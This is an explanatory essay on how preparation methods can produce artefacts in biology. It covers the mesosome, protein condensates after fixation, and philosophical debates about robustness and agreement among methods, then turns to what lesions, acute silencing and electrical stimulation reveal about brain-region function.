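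They proposed that unfixed cells contain mesosomes that freeze-fracture usually fails to show. A break along the surface of a mesosome leaves a clear bulge or hollow, but if the break cuts straight across, the mesosome may be indistinguishable from the cytoplasm around it. On this account, fixatives and glycerol reveal mesosomes by making surface breaks more common. The objection was reasonable, and the glycerol results seemed to support it, since glycerol isn't a fixative and the mesosomes seen with it lay in much the same places as those in fixed cells.

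If glycerol and glutaraldehyde change how membranes break, they might be expected to have a similar effect on the ordinary cell membrane. Higgins and Daneo-Moore checked and found no difference there, which was a problem for this explanation. They had to suppose that the mesosome's membrane reacted differently. Glycerol at 20% is also a large disturbance and could itself have folded the membrane. Chilling seemed to have an effect too, because some of the mesosomes in cold cells had turned inside out.

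Two years later the same group followed the change over time, although they had to freeze the cells to see them. Higgins, Tsien and Daneo-Moore (1976), in *Organization of mesosomes in fixed and unfixed cells*, added glutaraldehyde to cells at 3 °C and at 37 °C. Mesosomes became more frequent as the glutaraldehyde linked neighbouring amino acids together. They appeared first near the edge of the cell, usually attached to the membrane at the cross wall. Later their bodies had moved, but the points of attachment had not.

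The rise in frequency alone is consistent with either view, since cross-linking might gradually make hidden mesosomes visible. The movement is much harder to explain this way, because a chemical that only reveals a structure should not shift it across the cell. Higgins and colleagues still thought that unfixed cells contained a precursor of the mesosome. If they were right, the fixative produced the large folded body in the middle of the cell by distorting something real.

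### How a fixative makes folds

In the same year, Manuel Silva and colleagues asked in the title of a paper whether mesosomes were "real structures or artifacts". Nanninga credits them with extensive microscopic and biochemical experiments on how mesosomes vary after chemical fixation. By the end of the decade, the evidence suggested that the fixative damages the membrane, which then folds inwards before the chemicals can stabilise it. Hans Ebersold and colleagues called mesosomes "method dependent artifacts" in the title of a 1981 paper.

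Later work on other cells suggests one way folds can form. *Loose Morphology and High Dynamism of OSER Structures* (2021) examined stacks of internal membrane and found convoluted shapes after chemical fixation but never after high-pressure freezing. It also describes how aldehyde fixatives in human cells shrank small round compartments called endosomes into irregular shapes with broad protruding tubes. The fixatives reduced the compartments' volume but not the length of the membrane around them.

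Folding is hard to avoid when a cell shrinks. A sphere that loses half its volume needs only 63% of its original surface to remain a smooth sphere, because area varies with the two-thirds power of volume. The other 37% of the membrane has to bulge, flatten or fold. Bacteria have a stiff wall, and the fixatives injured their membranes in other ways, so shrinkage may be only part of the explanation for the mesosome. But the calculation shows that a fixative can produce an elaborate structure without adding any material to the cell.

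Freeze-substitution dealt with the objection that freeze-fracture had missed the mesosomes. The microscopist freezes the cells rapidly and then keeps them cold, typically at about −80 to −90 °C, while a solvent such as acetone slowly replaces the ice. The solvent usually contains a fixative, which takes effect as the sample warms, when little water remains for the membranes to move in. The microscopist then embeds the cells in plastic and slices them. A slice cuts through any mesosome in its path, regardless of how the mesosome would have fractured.

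By the mid to late 1980s, after such methods had improved, most bacteriologists accepted that living cells do not contain mesosomes. Ryter and Kellenberger, whose recipe had produced so many of them, co-authored a 1985 study of bacterial DNA that used ultrarapid freezing and freeze-substitution.

The case against the mesosome was far stronger than the earlier case against the Golgi apparatus, because researchers could compare fixed cells with cells frozen alive. They found that the mesosome's frequency, shape and position depended on which chemical they used and how long it had acted, and they could explain this physically. No single result was enough to reject the mesosome, since freezing might have hidden real mesosomes and a fixative might have revealed them. Philosophers still disagree about which kind of reasoning mattered most. In *Mesosomes*, Hudson (1999) rejects the view that it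 was agreement among methods.

### Folds in damaged cells

A few researchers still thought that the evidence was inconclusive, or that some mesosomes might be real even if most were not. The second claim is hard to refute because "mesosome" refers to tubes, sacs and layered sheets in many species, and the detailed comparisons covered only some of them.

Researchers also keep finding similar folds in bacteria exposed to antibiotics or to defensins, small proteins that animals use to kill microbes. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* (2022) compared *B. subtilis* grown for 12 hours with and without diaphorin, a toxin from a bacterium that lives inside an insect. Mesosome-like structures were frequent in the treated cells, and in extreme cases filled them, but were inconspicuous in the untreated ones. *Potential antivirulence and antibiofilm activities of sub-MIC of oxacillin*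 (2024) reports such structures in *Staphylococcus aureus* exposed to the antibiotic oxacillin at one-eighth of the dose needed to stop its growth.

The diaphorin experiment had untreated controls, so the toxin must have contributed to the difference between the groups. It may have folded the membranes while the cells were alive, or only weakened them so that they folded more readily in the fixative. Cryofixing treated cells would help to distinguish these possibilities. Either way, the results fit the view that bacterial membranes tend to fold when damaged. A mesosome in a section can therefore be useful evidence of damage, even though it doesn't do much to show that the cell has such an organelle.

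### Protein droplets before and after fixation

The problem has returned in research on condensates, which are concentrated droplets of protein and other molecules without a membrane. Miné-Hattab (2023) says in *When fixation creates fiction* that about 30% of the proteins in the mammalian cell nucleus are organised into condensates. Some condensates are thought to form by liquid–liquid phase separation, much as oil separates from water. Many of the proteins involved have floppy stretches, called intrinsically disordered regions, which repeatedly stick to one another and let go. Biologists have often inferred such droplets from bright spots, or puncta, in cells fixed with paraformaldehyde, a chemical that cross-links proteins.

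In *Fixation can change the appearance of phase separation in living cells*, Irgen-Gioro, Yoshida and colleagues (2022) photographed the same human cells alive and again after ten minutes in 4% paraformaldehyde. Each of three groups of cells made large amounts of a disordered region from one protein, EWS, FUS or TAF15, joined to a fluorescent tag. After fixation, the fluorescent spots in all three groups were more numerous, larger and brighter against their surroundings. In one cell, the EWS fragment had been spread evenly through the nucleus but formed many distinct spots after fixation. In cells with the FUS fragment, the change began as soon as the fixative arrived and levelled off after about 100 seconds.

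Fixation could also remove puncta. The TAF15 fragment gained them when labeled with the fluorescent protein EGFP, but lost them when labeled with HaloTag. Paraformaldehyde concentrations from 1% to 8% all changed how the EWS fragment looked, and adding some glutaraldehyde didn't prevent this. But fixation made no significant difference to full-length FUS, or to the cancer-causing protein EWS::FLI1 at the levels cells naturally produce.

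Irgen-Gioro and colleagues explain both effects by how fast proteins move and how fast the fixative traps them. In their model, a protein molecule enters a droplet at rate *k*₁ and leaves at rate *k*₂. The fixative permanently traps molecules inside droplets at rate *k*₃ and molecules outside at rate *k*₄. If *k*₃ and *k*₄ are equal, the fixed cell has the same share of protein in droplets as the living cell. If trapping is faster inside, molecules that enter a droplet tend to get stuck there, while those still outside can enter, so the droplets grow as they gain protein from their surroundings. If trapping is faster outside, the droplets shrink.

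When molecules move in and out of droplets much faster than the fixative traps them, the final share in droplets is *pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*), where *p* is the starting share and *r* = *k*₃/*k*₄ is the trapping rate inside droplets divided by the rate outside. If 20% of the protein starts in droplets and trapping is four times as fast inside them, the fixed cell will show 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.8), or 50%. If trapping is four times as fast outside, it will show only about 6%. But if the fixative acts much faster than the molecules move, the share stays near 20% in both cases, because nearly every molecule is trapped where it was.

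To test the role of speed, the team compared the HaloTag version of the TAF15 fragment, which loses its puncta when fixed, with an engineered version that keeps them. Fixation was complete within one to two minutes for both. Single-molecule tracking in living cells showed that molecules of the HaloTag version stayed in a droplet for about 10 seconds on average, and those of the engineered version for about 64. This matches the model's prediction, but the comparison covers only two proteins, and the engineered one also contained a part that assembles into clusters of 24.

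Another experiment used glycine, a small amino acid that competes with proteins for the fixative. The TAF15 fragment with a third tag, DsRed2, normally gained thousands of small puncta on fixation. With glycine present, many small puncta vanished instead, and large ones turned into hollow rings. This supports the idea that the chemistry of trapping matters, but the experiment did not isolate that chemistry, because glycine had already doubled the share of protein in droplets, from 18% to 36%, before fixation.

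Earlier studies of DNA-binding proteins had found only that fixation missed proteins that stayed bound for less than about five seconds. Irgen-Gioro and colleagues suspect that disordered regions behave differently because their reactive parts are more exposed, so the regions cross-link quickly when crowded in a droplet. They have not yet measured the trapping rates that would confirm this.

They recommend checking puncta in living cells, using gene editing to label the cell's own copy of the protein so that the cell makes it in normal amounts. This avoids both the fixative and the artificially high protein levels of most of their experiments. It still requires a label, and the choice of label could affect whether the protein forms droplets, because EGFP and DsRed2 can pair up with copies of themselves while HaloTag cannot.

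## What does agreement among methods prove?

Biologists who doubt an image usually try to reproduce the result with a different method. A result is called robust when several methods agree on it and their possible errors are independent, and most philosophers treat robustness as good evidence that a structure is real. The mesosome is a difficult case for this view because it appeared under various preparations for about fifteen years before bacteriologists stopped regarding it as real. Philosophers still disagree about whether the case reveals a flaw in the reasoning or only a mistake in applying it.

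### The argument from coincidence

In "Microscopes", a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, Ian Hacking describes an experiment from his first time in a laboratory. A low-power electron microscope shows small dark dots in blood platelets, even without staining. They are called dense bodies, which means only that they are dense to electrons. They might have been important in the biology of blood or artefacts of the microscope.

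To find out, Hacking's mentor Richard Skaer mounted slices of platelets on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square. He photographed them in the electron microscope, picked out those with striking arrangements of dots, stained them with a fluorescent dye and photographed them again in a fluorescence microscope. Using the letters, he found the same part of the same cell in both pictures, and the dots were in the same places. Skaer had expected to prove that the dense bodies were artefacts, but five minutes with the finished pictures convinced him that he was wrong.

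An electron microscope forms an image from electrons that pass through the sample, while a fluorescence microscope uses light the sample re-emits. Hacking argues that these processes have almost nothing in common, so it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both kept producing the same false pattern. He does not offer this as a general proof that successful theories are true. Skaer could see that the dots matched without a theory of dense bodies or any idea what they were.

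Hacking also thinks that trust in the pictures depends surprisingly little on theories of the instrument. Physicists once believed that the field emission microscope showed something like the shadows of molecules. They later decided that it worked by diffraction, the bending and spreading of waves around an object, but they kept trusting the same images.

Microscopists can also test their instruments on something they have made. The lettered grid starts as a large pen-and-ink drawing, which the makers shrink photographically and reproduce in metal. Almost every kind of microscope then shows the letters that were in the drawing. Anyone who doubts that the letters are there must suppose that a dozen unrelated instruments all make the same mistake, and that this mistake happens to reproduce the original drawing. But the grid tests only the microscope, because metal needs no fixing and so can't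 show what a fixative does to a cell.

Hacking calls agreement an excellent reason for belief but not a conclusive one. In his example, Skaer had to put the same slices under both microscopes to compare them, so any change in the platelets before they reached the grid would have appeared in both pictures. This was harmless for Skaer, who suspected the electron microscope, but it matters for the mesosome, which the fixative produced. A fixed bacterium does contain folded membrane, so a dozen different microscopes would all have shown it.

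### Illusory robustness

Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) had already given a more general account, which covers measurements and mathematical models as well as microscopes. In this account, researchers compare several independent ways of detecting or deriving something and look for what stays the same. They then work out the conditions under which this holds and explain the cases in which it doesn't. Disagreement between methods can be more informative than agreement. Bacteriologists, for example, learned more about the mesosome from the difference between fixed and frozen cells than from years of similar-looking sections.

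Wimsatt borrowed his mathematics from the theory of reliability. If an argument has *m* steps and each has an independent probability *p* of error, the argument is sound with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*. With ten steps and a 10% risk at each, that is about 35%. If there are instead *m* independent arguments for the same conclusion, and any one of them would be enough, they all fail with probability *p*^*m*. With three arguments and a 10% risk for each, that is one in a thousand. Adding an independent argument therefore helps even if it is weaker than the others.

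The formula requires the errors to be independent, and Wimsatt warns that researchers often assume this on poor evidence. His main example concerns group selection, the idea that natural selection can act on groups of organisms as well as on individuals. The biologist Michael Wade surveyed twelve mathematical models of group selection, and almost all predicted that it would rarely matter in nature. But in Wade's own experiments with flour beetles, it was often strong enough to overwhelm individual selection acting in the opposite direction.

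Wade returned to the models and found five common simplifying assumptions. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. Each assumption was biologically unrealistic and on its own weakened group selection. Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so they had not all been trying to get this result. Wimsatt blames their shared simplifying habits, such as thinking of a group as just a collection of individuals.

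According to *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, agreement between two models does not support a result that follows from a false assumption they share. The same applies to two methods of studying cells when a preparation step they share produces the result.

### What a shared step costs

Suppose a biologist thinks there is a 20% chance that a structure is real, which is odds of 1 to 4. Each of three methods always shows the structure if it is real, and shows it with probability 0.2 if it isn't. A positive result from one method is therefore 1/0.2, or five, times as likely if the structure is real. The biologist multiplies the odds by five, which gives 5 to 4, or a probability of about 56%.

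If the methods' errors are independent, all three will show a false structure with probability 0.2³, or 0.008. Their agreement is therefore 125 times likelier if the structure is real, and the odds become 125 to 4, or about 97%. (The remaining 3% is larger than 0.008 because the structure was unlikely to begin with.)

Now suppose all three methods use the same fixative, and the fixative causes all their errors. Whenever one method shows a false structure, the other two do too. The probability of false agreement is still 0.2, so the odds after three results are 5 to 4, the same as after one.

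Most real methods share some sources of error but not others. Suppose a shared step creates a false structure with probability 0.1, and independent errors raise each method's total probability of showing a false structure to 0.2. If the structure is not real, the probability that all the methods show it is still at least 0.1, however many methods there are. Their agreement is therefore at most ten times as likely if the structure is real as if it is not, so odds that start at 1 to 4 cannot rise above 10 to 4.

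| Methods that agree | Their errors | Odds that the structure is real | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | – | 5 to 4 | 56% |
| Three | All from a shared step | 5 to 4 | 56% |
| Any number | Half from a shared step | At most 10 to 4 | 71% |
| Two | Independent | 25 to 4 | 86% |
| Three | Independent | 125 to 4 | 97% |

Agreement between two methods with independent errors is better evidence that a structure belongs to the system than agreement among a hundred methods that share half their errors. A biologist who has used one fixative should therefore look for a method that avoids that fixative's possible effects, instead of collecting more images that depend on it.

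### Palade's particles

Agreement among methods worked in George Palade's research on ribosomes, the particles on which cells build proteins. In the early 1950s Palade, who had recently dismissed the Golgi apparatus as an artefact, noticed tiny dense particles in electron micrographs, some attached to membranes inside the cell and others loose. The particles were suspect because they were too small to see with a light microscope, and because microscopists knew that osmium tetroxide and heavy-metal stains could leave tiny deposits not present in the original sample.

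Palade found the particles with two fixatives, osmium tetroxide and an aldehyde. According to Kondo and Hipkaeo, the cells fixed with aldehyde alone looked poorly preserved but still contained the particles in the expected numbers and places. The particles could not have been osmium deposits, since those cells had received no osmium.

This was weaker evidence against the idea that fixation makes protein clump into granules. If Palade had relied only on his two fixatives, a sceptic could have pointed to Fischer's peptone, in which five fixatives had all produced false granules.

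The distribution of the particles made this less likely. Their number varied between cell types but was fairly constant within each type. Loose particles were most common in embryonic and rapidly dividing cells, and attached ones at sites such as the base of gland cells that secrete protein. On membranes seen face-on, the particles often formed rows, loops, spirals and rosettes. This evidence was not conclusive either, because fixation might still have produced a pattern by acting on existing differences between cells.

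Biochemists ran a check that used no fixative. They broke open fresh cells, spun the contents in a centrifuge and recovered RNA-rich particles about the same size as those seen in osmium-fixed cells. Breaking cells open creates its own artefacts, because it tears internal membranes into fragments, but there was no obvious reason for it to produce the same particles as osmium.

In 1957, Russell Steere used similar reasoning when he introduced a method of preparing frozen samples for the electron microscope. According to *The invention of freeze fracture EM*, he claimed only that any artefacts from freezing should differ from those of chemical fixation, not that freezing produced none.

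### Did the mesosome pass the test?

The historian Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that the mesosome was a test case for robustness and that robustness had failed the test. *Defending Robustness* (Culp 1994) summarises his argument. For fifteen years, electron microscopists treated pictures of specimens prepared in various ways as evidence for mesosomes, then concluded that the preparation had created the mesosomes. Rasmussen held that they had not used robustness to decide reliably between conflicting observations.

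Freeze-etching makes this objection harder to dismiss. Once Nanninga had described mesosomes in freeze-etched bacteria in 1968, a microscopist could have cited two very different techniques as evidence that mesosomes were real.

Rasmussen also thought the microscopists' reasoning was circular, in a way that the sociologist Harry Collins had described in the search for gravitational waves. Physicists could not tell whether a detector worked without knowing whether there were waves for it to detect, and they could not know that without a working detector. Collins called this the experimenter's regress. If a frozen bacterium shows no mesosomes, freezing might have preserved the cell well, or it might have hidden the mesosomes. If researchers choose between these explanations according to whether they already believe in mesosomes, the experiment gives them no evidence either way.

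Sylvia Culp argues in *Defending Robustness* that a more complete reading of the research supports the opposite conclusion. In her account, the more robust body of data eventually counted against the mesosome, and microscopists used robustness, with good reason, to decide that it was an artefact.

Culp's reading fits the later evidence well. The recipes for thin sections varied, but nearly all of them exposed living cells to a slow-acting chemical fixative. Their agreement was therefore weaker evidence for the mesosome than the number of recipes suggested, because most of them could have shared the same source of error. Microscopists could have recognized this without knowing that fixation was at fault, just by noticing that nearly all of their sections depended on it.

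The agreement between sections and freeze-etching was also weaker than it looked. Both techniques sometimes showed mesosomes, but Higgins and Daneo-Moore later found them far less often in cells frozen without chemicals than in fixed ones. Two methods that both show a structure may still disagree about how often it appears.

Rasmussen was still right that agreement among preparations misled competent people for years. If robustness means only that a structure keeps appearing when the preparation method changes, the mesosome is a counterexample to the claim that robust structures are real. On Wimsatt's stricter definition, the mesosome's robustness was illusory.

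### Judging which method to trust

Hudson rejects both Rasmussen's scepticism and Culp's defence. He argues that microbiologists worked out which preparation was reliable and believed its results, an approach he calls reliable process reasoning. Rasmussen later claimed that the mesosome research had no constant method, only "methodological flux". Hudson replied in *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology* (2003), where he re-examined the same research articles and found reliable process reasoning throughout.

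Much of the record supports Hudson. Some of the reasons researchers had to trust rapid freezing, such as its speed and the recovery of frozen yeast, did not depend on agreement with other methods. These reasons also offer a way out of Rasmussen's circle, because researchers could establish them without knowing whether bacteria have mesosomes.

Extending the earlier calculation shows why the reliability of freezing mattered so much. Suppose that several fixed preparations with a shared error have left the odds at 5 to 4 in favour of a structure, and that a frozen sample then shows nothing. If freezing misses a real structure 10% of the time, and correctly shows nothing 95% of the time when there is no structure, the probability that the structure is real falls from 56% to about 12%. If freezing misses a real structure half of the time, the probability falls only to about 40%. Higgins and Daneo-Moore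 suggested that freeze-fracture failed to show most mesosomes, which amounts to a high miss rate.

That dispute was about how well freeze-fracture worked, so counting the methods that agreed could not settle it, but agreement did help to resolve it. Freeze-substitution did not depend on how a mesosome fractured, so when it also showed no mesosomes, it became much less plausible that freeze-fracture had hidden them. Hudson explains well why researchers trusted freezing, but he leaves out the value of a second method that did not share the disputed step.

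He went further in his book *Seeing Things*, arguing that when one method is the most reliable, scientists can ignore the others. The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews answers with an example from medicine. Suppose a small randomised trial finds that a drug reduces the risk of death by 2%, while ten large studies using a less trusted method find that it increases the risk by 1%. Doctors should not ignore the ten studies just because the trial used a better method. The reviewer concludes that robustness is useful but fallible, and thinks the mesosome demonstrates this.

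### Coincidence and common cause

Hudson's latest objection, in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science* (2026), is more general. Philosophers often call two methods independent if, once we know that a claim is true, knowing the result of one doesn't help us predict the result of the other. Hudson objects that repeating an experiment with a trivial change meets this condition. Scientists could then build up support for a claim simply by repeating the experiment, which he considers absurd.

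This objection considers only whether the results are independent if the claim is true. The calculation also requires them to be independent if the claim is false, and repeats usually aren't, because a fixative that has created a false structure once will probably do so again. The three methods with a shared fixative meet the first requirement but not the second. If the structure is real, each method is certain to show it, so one result doesn't help predict the others. If it isn't real, the methods are either all right or all wrong. Hudson states both requirements later in the paper.

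Hudson's stronger example develops a case from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. Ten witnesses near a crime report the same six-character number plate. If each character can be any of 26 letters or ten digits, there are more than two billion possible plates, so the witnesses did not all guess the same one by luck. The obvious explanation is that they read the plate correctly, but Hudson supposes that the driver had a trick plate that displayed false characters. The witnesses would then all give the same specific but false report.

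The fixative acted like the trick plate in the mesosome's case. Hacking's argument is effective against coincidence, which becomes less likely as the agreement becomes more detailed. But it doesn't rule out a shared cause of error, because agreement produced by a shared cause is not a coincidence.

Hudson suggests that scientists should instead use different methods to discover *different* properties of a thing, and see whether these fit together. Someone who finds that an object is sweet, crunchy and whitish inside can conclude that it is probably an apple. Research on the ribosome fits this approach quite well, since microscopists found where the particles were and biochemists found that they contained RNA.

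But researchers still had to show that the particles in the centrifuge were the ones in the pictures. They did this partly by comparing sizes, which is ordinary agreement about the same property. Other properties of the mesosome, such as its position beside new cross walls and its contact with DNA, also seemed to fit together. Most of those observations came from chemically fixed sections, so one error could affect all of them. Coherence, like agreement, therefore needs independent sources of error.

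### Tests that could have exposed the error

William Bechtel, a philosopher who has studied the history of cell biology, proposes that biologists judge results from a new technique by three criteria: whether they show a definite structure, agree with the results of other techniques, and fit a plausible theory. This describes well what persuades biologists. Palade's particles eventually did well on all three criteria, but by the late 1960s so did the mesosome. Sections showed distinct folds of membrane, freeze-etching seemed to confirm them, and bacteriologists had a plausible theory in which the chromosome needed an anchor on the membrane. The criteria explain why sensible people believed in the mesosome, but applying them would not have revealed that it was an artefact.

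The philosopher Deborah Mayo demands more, arguing that a result is good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one that would probably have exposed the error if the claim were false. Another slow chemical fixative was a poor test of whether mesosomes were real, since it would probably have folded the membrane too. In the earlier example, a fourth method with the same faulty fixative would have had no chance of exposing a false structure shown by the first three, whereas a method with independent errors would have had an 80% chance. Rapid freezing was a much better test, provided that it did not often miss real mesosomes, and the claim that mesosomes were real failed it.

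Mayo's requirement fits the record better than a simple preference for agreement, because it explains why many fixed sections provided so little evidence and a smaller number of frozen samples provided so much. It also explains why the same experiment can test well for one error and poorly for another. Palade's aldehyde would have exposed osmium deposits, but it might not have exposed clumped protein, for which the unfixed particles from the centrifuge were a better test.

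Jonah Schupbach has applied a similar idea to robustness. For him, a new method is usefully different if it can rule out a rival explanation that the earlier methods left open. In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) contrasts this account with the usual one, which explains the diversity of methods in terms of probabilistic independence, and examines the limits of Schupbach's account when the "methods" are mathematical models.

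Both proposals work best when researchers can say what might have gone wrong. In the early 1960s few bacteriologists had reason to think that osmium folded membranes, so they had no obvious reason to test for it. A very different method can be useful even when the possible faults are unknown. Steere could not list the artefacts of freezing or of chemical fixation, but he could see that the two procedures had little in common, and that an unknown fault in one was unlikely to recur in the other.

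## Do lesions and electrical stimulation show what a brain region normally does?

To learn what a brain region does, neuroscientists have usually damaged or silenced it, or driven it with electric current, and watched how behaviour changed. A frozen brain cannot show them what the region does, although bacteriologists could check their fixed specimens against cells frozen alive. Because the rest of the brain is still working during the experiment, changing one region also affects the regions connected to it.

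### From damage to function

If an animal loses a brain region and can no longer do something, the natural conclusion is that the region did it. *One hundred years of neuropsychology* describes how nineteenth-century neurologists used this reasoning to find the "seat" of each function. Carl Wernicke, for example, thought that Broca's area, towards the front of the left hemisphere, held the "motor images" of words, and that damage there caused a disorder of speaking. He placed their "sound images" further back, in what is now Wernicke's area, where damage caused a disorder of understanding.

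A deficit after a lesion shows only that the remaining brain fails at a task when tested. The missing region may have performed the task itself, or it may have supplied something that another region needs to perform it.

The neurologist Constantin von Monakow called this kind of remote effect diaschisis, a loss of function in intact regions connected to the damaged one. According to *A Discussion of a Case of Paradoxical Ipsilateral Hemiparesis in a Patient*, he discussed the idea in 1897, was using the name by 1902 and reached the modern version in 1914. He thought that after less severe injuries the lost function returned passively as the diaschisis wore off. Brain scans have since confirmed that distant regions become less active after a stroke, according to *Diaschisis as Cerebello-Cortical Loop Dysfunction in Acute Ischemic Stroke*. *Prevalence and Imaging Correlates of Cerebral Diaschisis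 After Ischemic Stroke* finds that estimates of how often this happens vary widely with the patients, the time since the stroke and the definition of reduced activity.

A lesion can also fail to reveal a region's function, because the brain may have another way to perform it. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, gives the example of saccades, the rapid jumps the eyes make. The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus each have a direct connection to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes, and applying current to either produces a saccade. An animal that permanently loses one of these structures has only temporary trouble with saccades, but an animal that loses both has lasting trouble. A researcher who tested only animals that had recovered from losing one structure might conclude that neither matters for eye movements.

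Diaschisis makes a region look more important than it is, especially soon after the damage, while recovery makes it look less important. Waiting for diaschisis to pass gives the brain time to compensate, so there may be no point at which a lesion's effects clearly show what the region normally does.

Lesion results are also hard to interpret because some tasks are more easily disrupted than others. Suppose a brain injury lowers a patient's score on a speaking test from 90% to 50% but leaves the score for understanding at 90%. Speaking may simply be the harder task, which almost any injury would affect first. Neuropsychologists therefore look for another patient, with damage elsewhere, who speaks well but understands badly. This pair of results is called a double dissociation. Difficulty alone cannot explain it, because speaking would have to be both harder and easier than understanding.

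A double dissociation shows that two tasks depend on at least partly different things, but it doesn't show what either region contributes. Removing a fuse can stop an oven without affecting the taps, and closing a valve can do the reverse, but this doesn't show that the fuse produces the oven's heat. Each lesion might also disable a different distant region, an effect called diaschisis.

### Silenced for an hour or removed for good

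Drugs and light-sensitive proteins now let researchers silence a region for minutes or hours and test the animal before its brain has time to adapt. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) showed that this method has a serious weakness of its own, although many neuroscientists had seen it as the solution to the main weakness of lesions. In rats and zebra finches, suddenly silencing a region severely disrupted a learned skill that survived permanent removal of the same region.

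The rats had learned to press a lever twice, usually 700 milliseconds apart, for a drink of water, and each had developed its own precise sequence of paw movements. The researchers injected five trained rats with muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, in the part of the motor cortex that controls the forelimb. They tested the rats an hour and a half later, for only ten minutes so that they could not learn to compensate. The paw movements became disordered, and the rats came within 20% of the target interval on far fewer trials. Injections of salt solution on other days had no such effect.

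In an earlier study by the same laboratory, rats with much larger permanent lesions of the motor cortex could still perform the skill when first tested 5–10 days after surgery. One rat that took part in both experiments performed badly after the lowest dose of muscimol, but normally ten days after the researchers destroyed the region.

In five other rats, the researchers stimulated the motor cortex by switching on a light-activated protein there at the first lever press, for either 50 milliseconds or one second. This also disrupted the skill at both durations, even though the light caused no visible movement in a resting rat.

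The zebra finch experiments went further because biologists already knew much of the circuit for song. A region called Nif sends excitatory signals to another called HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the song. Five birds that lost Nif on both sides of the brain started singing again two days after surgery, and their songs were much as before. Another five received muscimol in Nif and typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs came to resemble the babbling of young birds. Birds that lose HVC also sing this way, which suggested that silencing Nif had disabled HVC.

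To check whether the songs had degraded because the drug leaked into HVC, the researchers injected the same dose 300–500 micrometres above Nif, closer to HVC, and the songs did not change. In two birds, injecting a third of the dose into Nif was enough to degrade the song. Others had earlier tried to silence Nif in adult birds and found no obvious effect, but Otchy and colleagues consider that result inconclusive, partly because of doubts about the amount of drug injected.

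They then recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side with an electric current, which avoided the day or two of silence that follows surgery. The current destroyed more than 80% of Nif in four of eleven birds, and these four began singing again after 1.3 hours on average. Background activity in HVC dropped sharply and then recovered, with about 37% of the loss remaining after 3.4 hours and 5% after ten. Some of the first songs were badly degraded. By the second day the song was reliably normal, and by the third the pattern of HVC activity during song differed from the original by no more than the normal drift in recordings. Across all eleven birds, HVC activity changed more when the current had destroyed more of Nif.

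This is diaschisis, observed from onset to disappearance. Otchy and colleagues think HVC recovered through homeostasis, in which neurons that receive too little input become more excitable until their activity returns to its usual level. In their computer model, HVC is a chain of 80 groups of neurons, each of which sets off the next. Removing the input from Nif left many neurons below the threshold for firing, so activity travelled down the chain more slowly and often stopped early. When the model neurons adjusted their thresholds, the chain worked again. The birds also sang more slowly and broke off more songs after losing Nif, then recovered. The researchers accept that other mechanisms could produce the same result.

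They call a region permissive for a behaviour if the behaviour suddenly fails without it, even though the region supplies none of the information the behaviour needs. An instructive region supplies information or computation that the rest of the brain cannot get elsewhere. They conclude that Nif and the motor cortex are permissive for these skills, although both may be instructive for others. The motor cortex, for instance, is needed to learn the lever task.

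The result did not surprise Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics. *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015) reports his view that temporary and permanent manipulations should be expected to differ, because the brain operates on several time scales.

### Had the animals relearned the skill?

The animals probably did not recover by relearning the task or finding a new way to do it, which is the usual explanation for recovery after a lesion. Otchy and colleagues chose these skills because they could prevent the animals from practising. The rat that had both treatments repeated its old paw movements in its first session after the lesion, and the birds that lost Nif on both sides sang their old songs on the first day they sang again. A relearned skill would have needed practice, and would probably have differed in its details.

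The evidence against relearning is stronger for the birds than for the rats. The average success rate reported for lesioned rats includes sessions from their second week of renewed training, so that average alone does not rule out relearning. The birds in the recording experiment also sang while they recovered, but the pattern of their HVC activity recovered mainly overnight, when they were not singing, which is hard to attribute to practice.

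Birds can also compensate without practice. If homeostasis made HVC more excitable, the bird's HVC had changed by the time it sang normally on the second day. The lesion therefore shows that a bird can produce its song without information from Nif, but not that an intact bird ignores this information. Otchy and colleagues make the stronger claim that neither region influences the skill under normal conditions, although each can. The saccade experiments show why this doesn't follow. Animals also recover from the loss of the frontal eye field alone, but it may still help to move the eyes of an intact animal that has both routes.

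In a later experiment on zebra finches, described in *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023) permanently silenced some of the inhibitory neurons in a circuit necessary for song. The song was severely disturbed for about two months and then returned precisely, although the neurons' activity had only partly recovered. An animal can thus regain its old behaviour with a circuit that works somewhat differently, and a researcher who looked only at the behaviour would miss the change.

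Sudden silencing therefore shows whether the rest of the brain can manage without the region's activity before it has had time to adjust, while permanent removal shows whether it can adjust to the loss. The comparison is more complicated in artificial networks, because later parts of the network can compensate for a deleted part within a single run, an effect called self-repair.

### Half a second of current

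Electrical stimulation activates a brain region instead of damaging it. If this produces a movement, the region may normally control that movement. Neurologists have used this reasoning since 1870, when Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig made animals twitch by applying brief electrical pulses to the cortex. Most later studies of the motor cortex also used bursts of less than 50 milliseconds, and they produced a rough map of the body's muscles, with the feet at the top of the brain and the face near the bottom.

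Graziano, Taylor and Moore (2002), in *Complex Movements Evoked by Microstimulation of Precentral Cortex*, stimulated sites in monkeys' precentral cortex for half a second, about as long as a monkey takes to reach for something. At one site in one of the two monkeys, the hand closed into a grip, turned towards the face and moved to the mouth, which opened. This happened on every trial, wherever the hand started. Stimulating other sites produced other postures. At 279 of the 324 sites tested (86%), stimulation reliably brought some part of the body to a particular final position.

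The postures formed a map, with stimulation at one end of the region producing higher hand positions and stimulation at the other end producing lower ones. Positions to the monkey's left or right varied roughly at right angles to this high-low axis. Graziano and colleagues proposed that the motor cortex and the neighbouring premotor cortex together form a map of the space around the body. Graziano later developed this into the idea that the motor cortex contains a map of useful natural actions, such as feeding and self-defence.

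The researchers knew that the stimulation was unnatural. It made monkeys abandon a reach for fruit, and a monkey already holding fruit would move its hand to the evoked posture before eating. When the researchers placed an obstacle in the way, the hand pressed against it until the current stopped, rather than going around it. They also warned that each site might influence many movements, with stimulation evoking only the most strongly represented.

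### Does the current replace normal activity?

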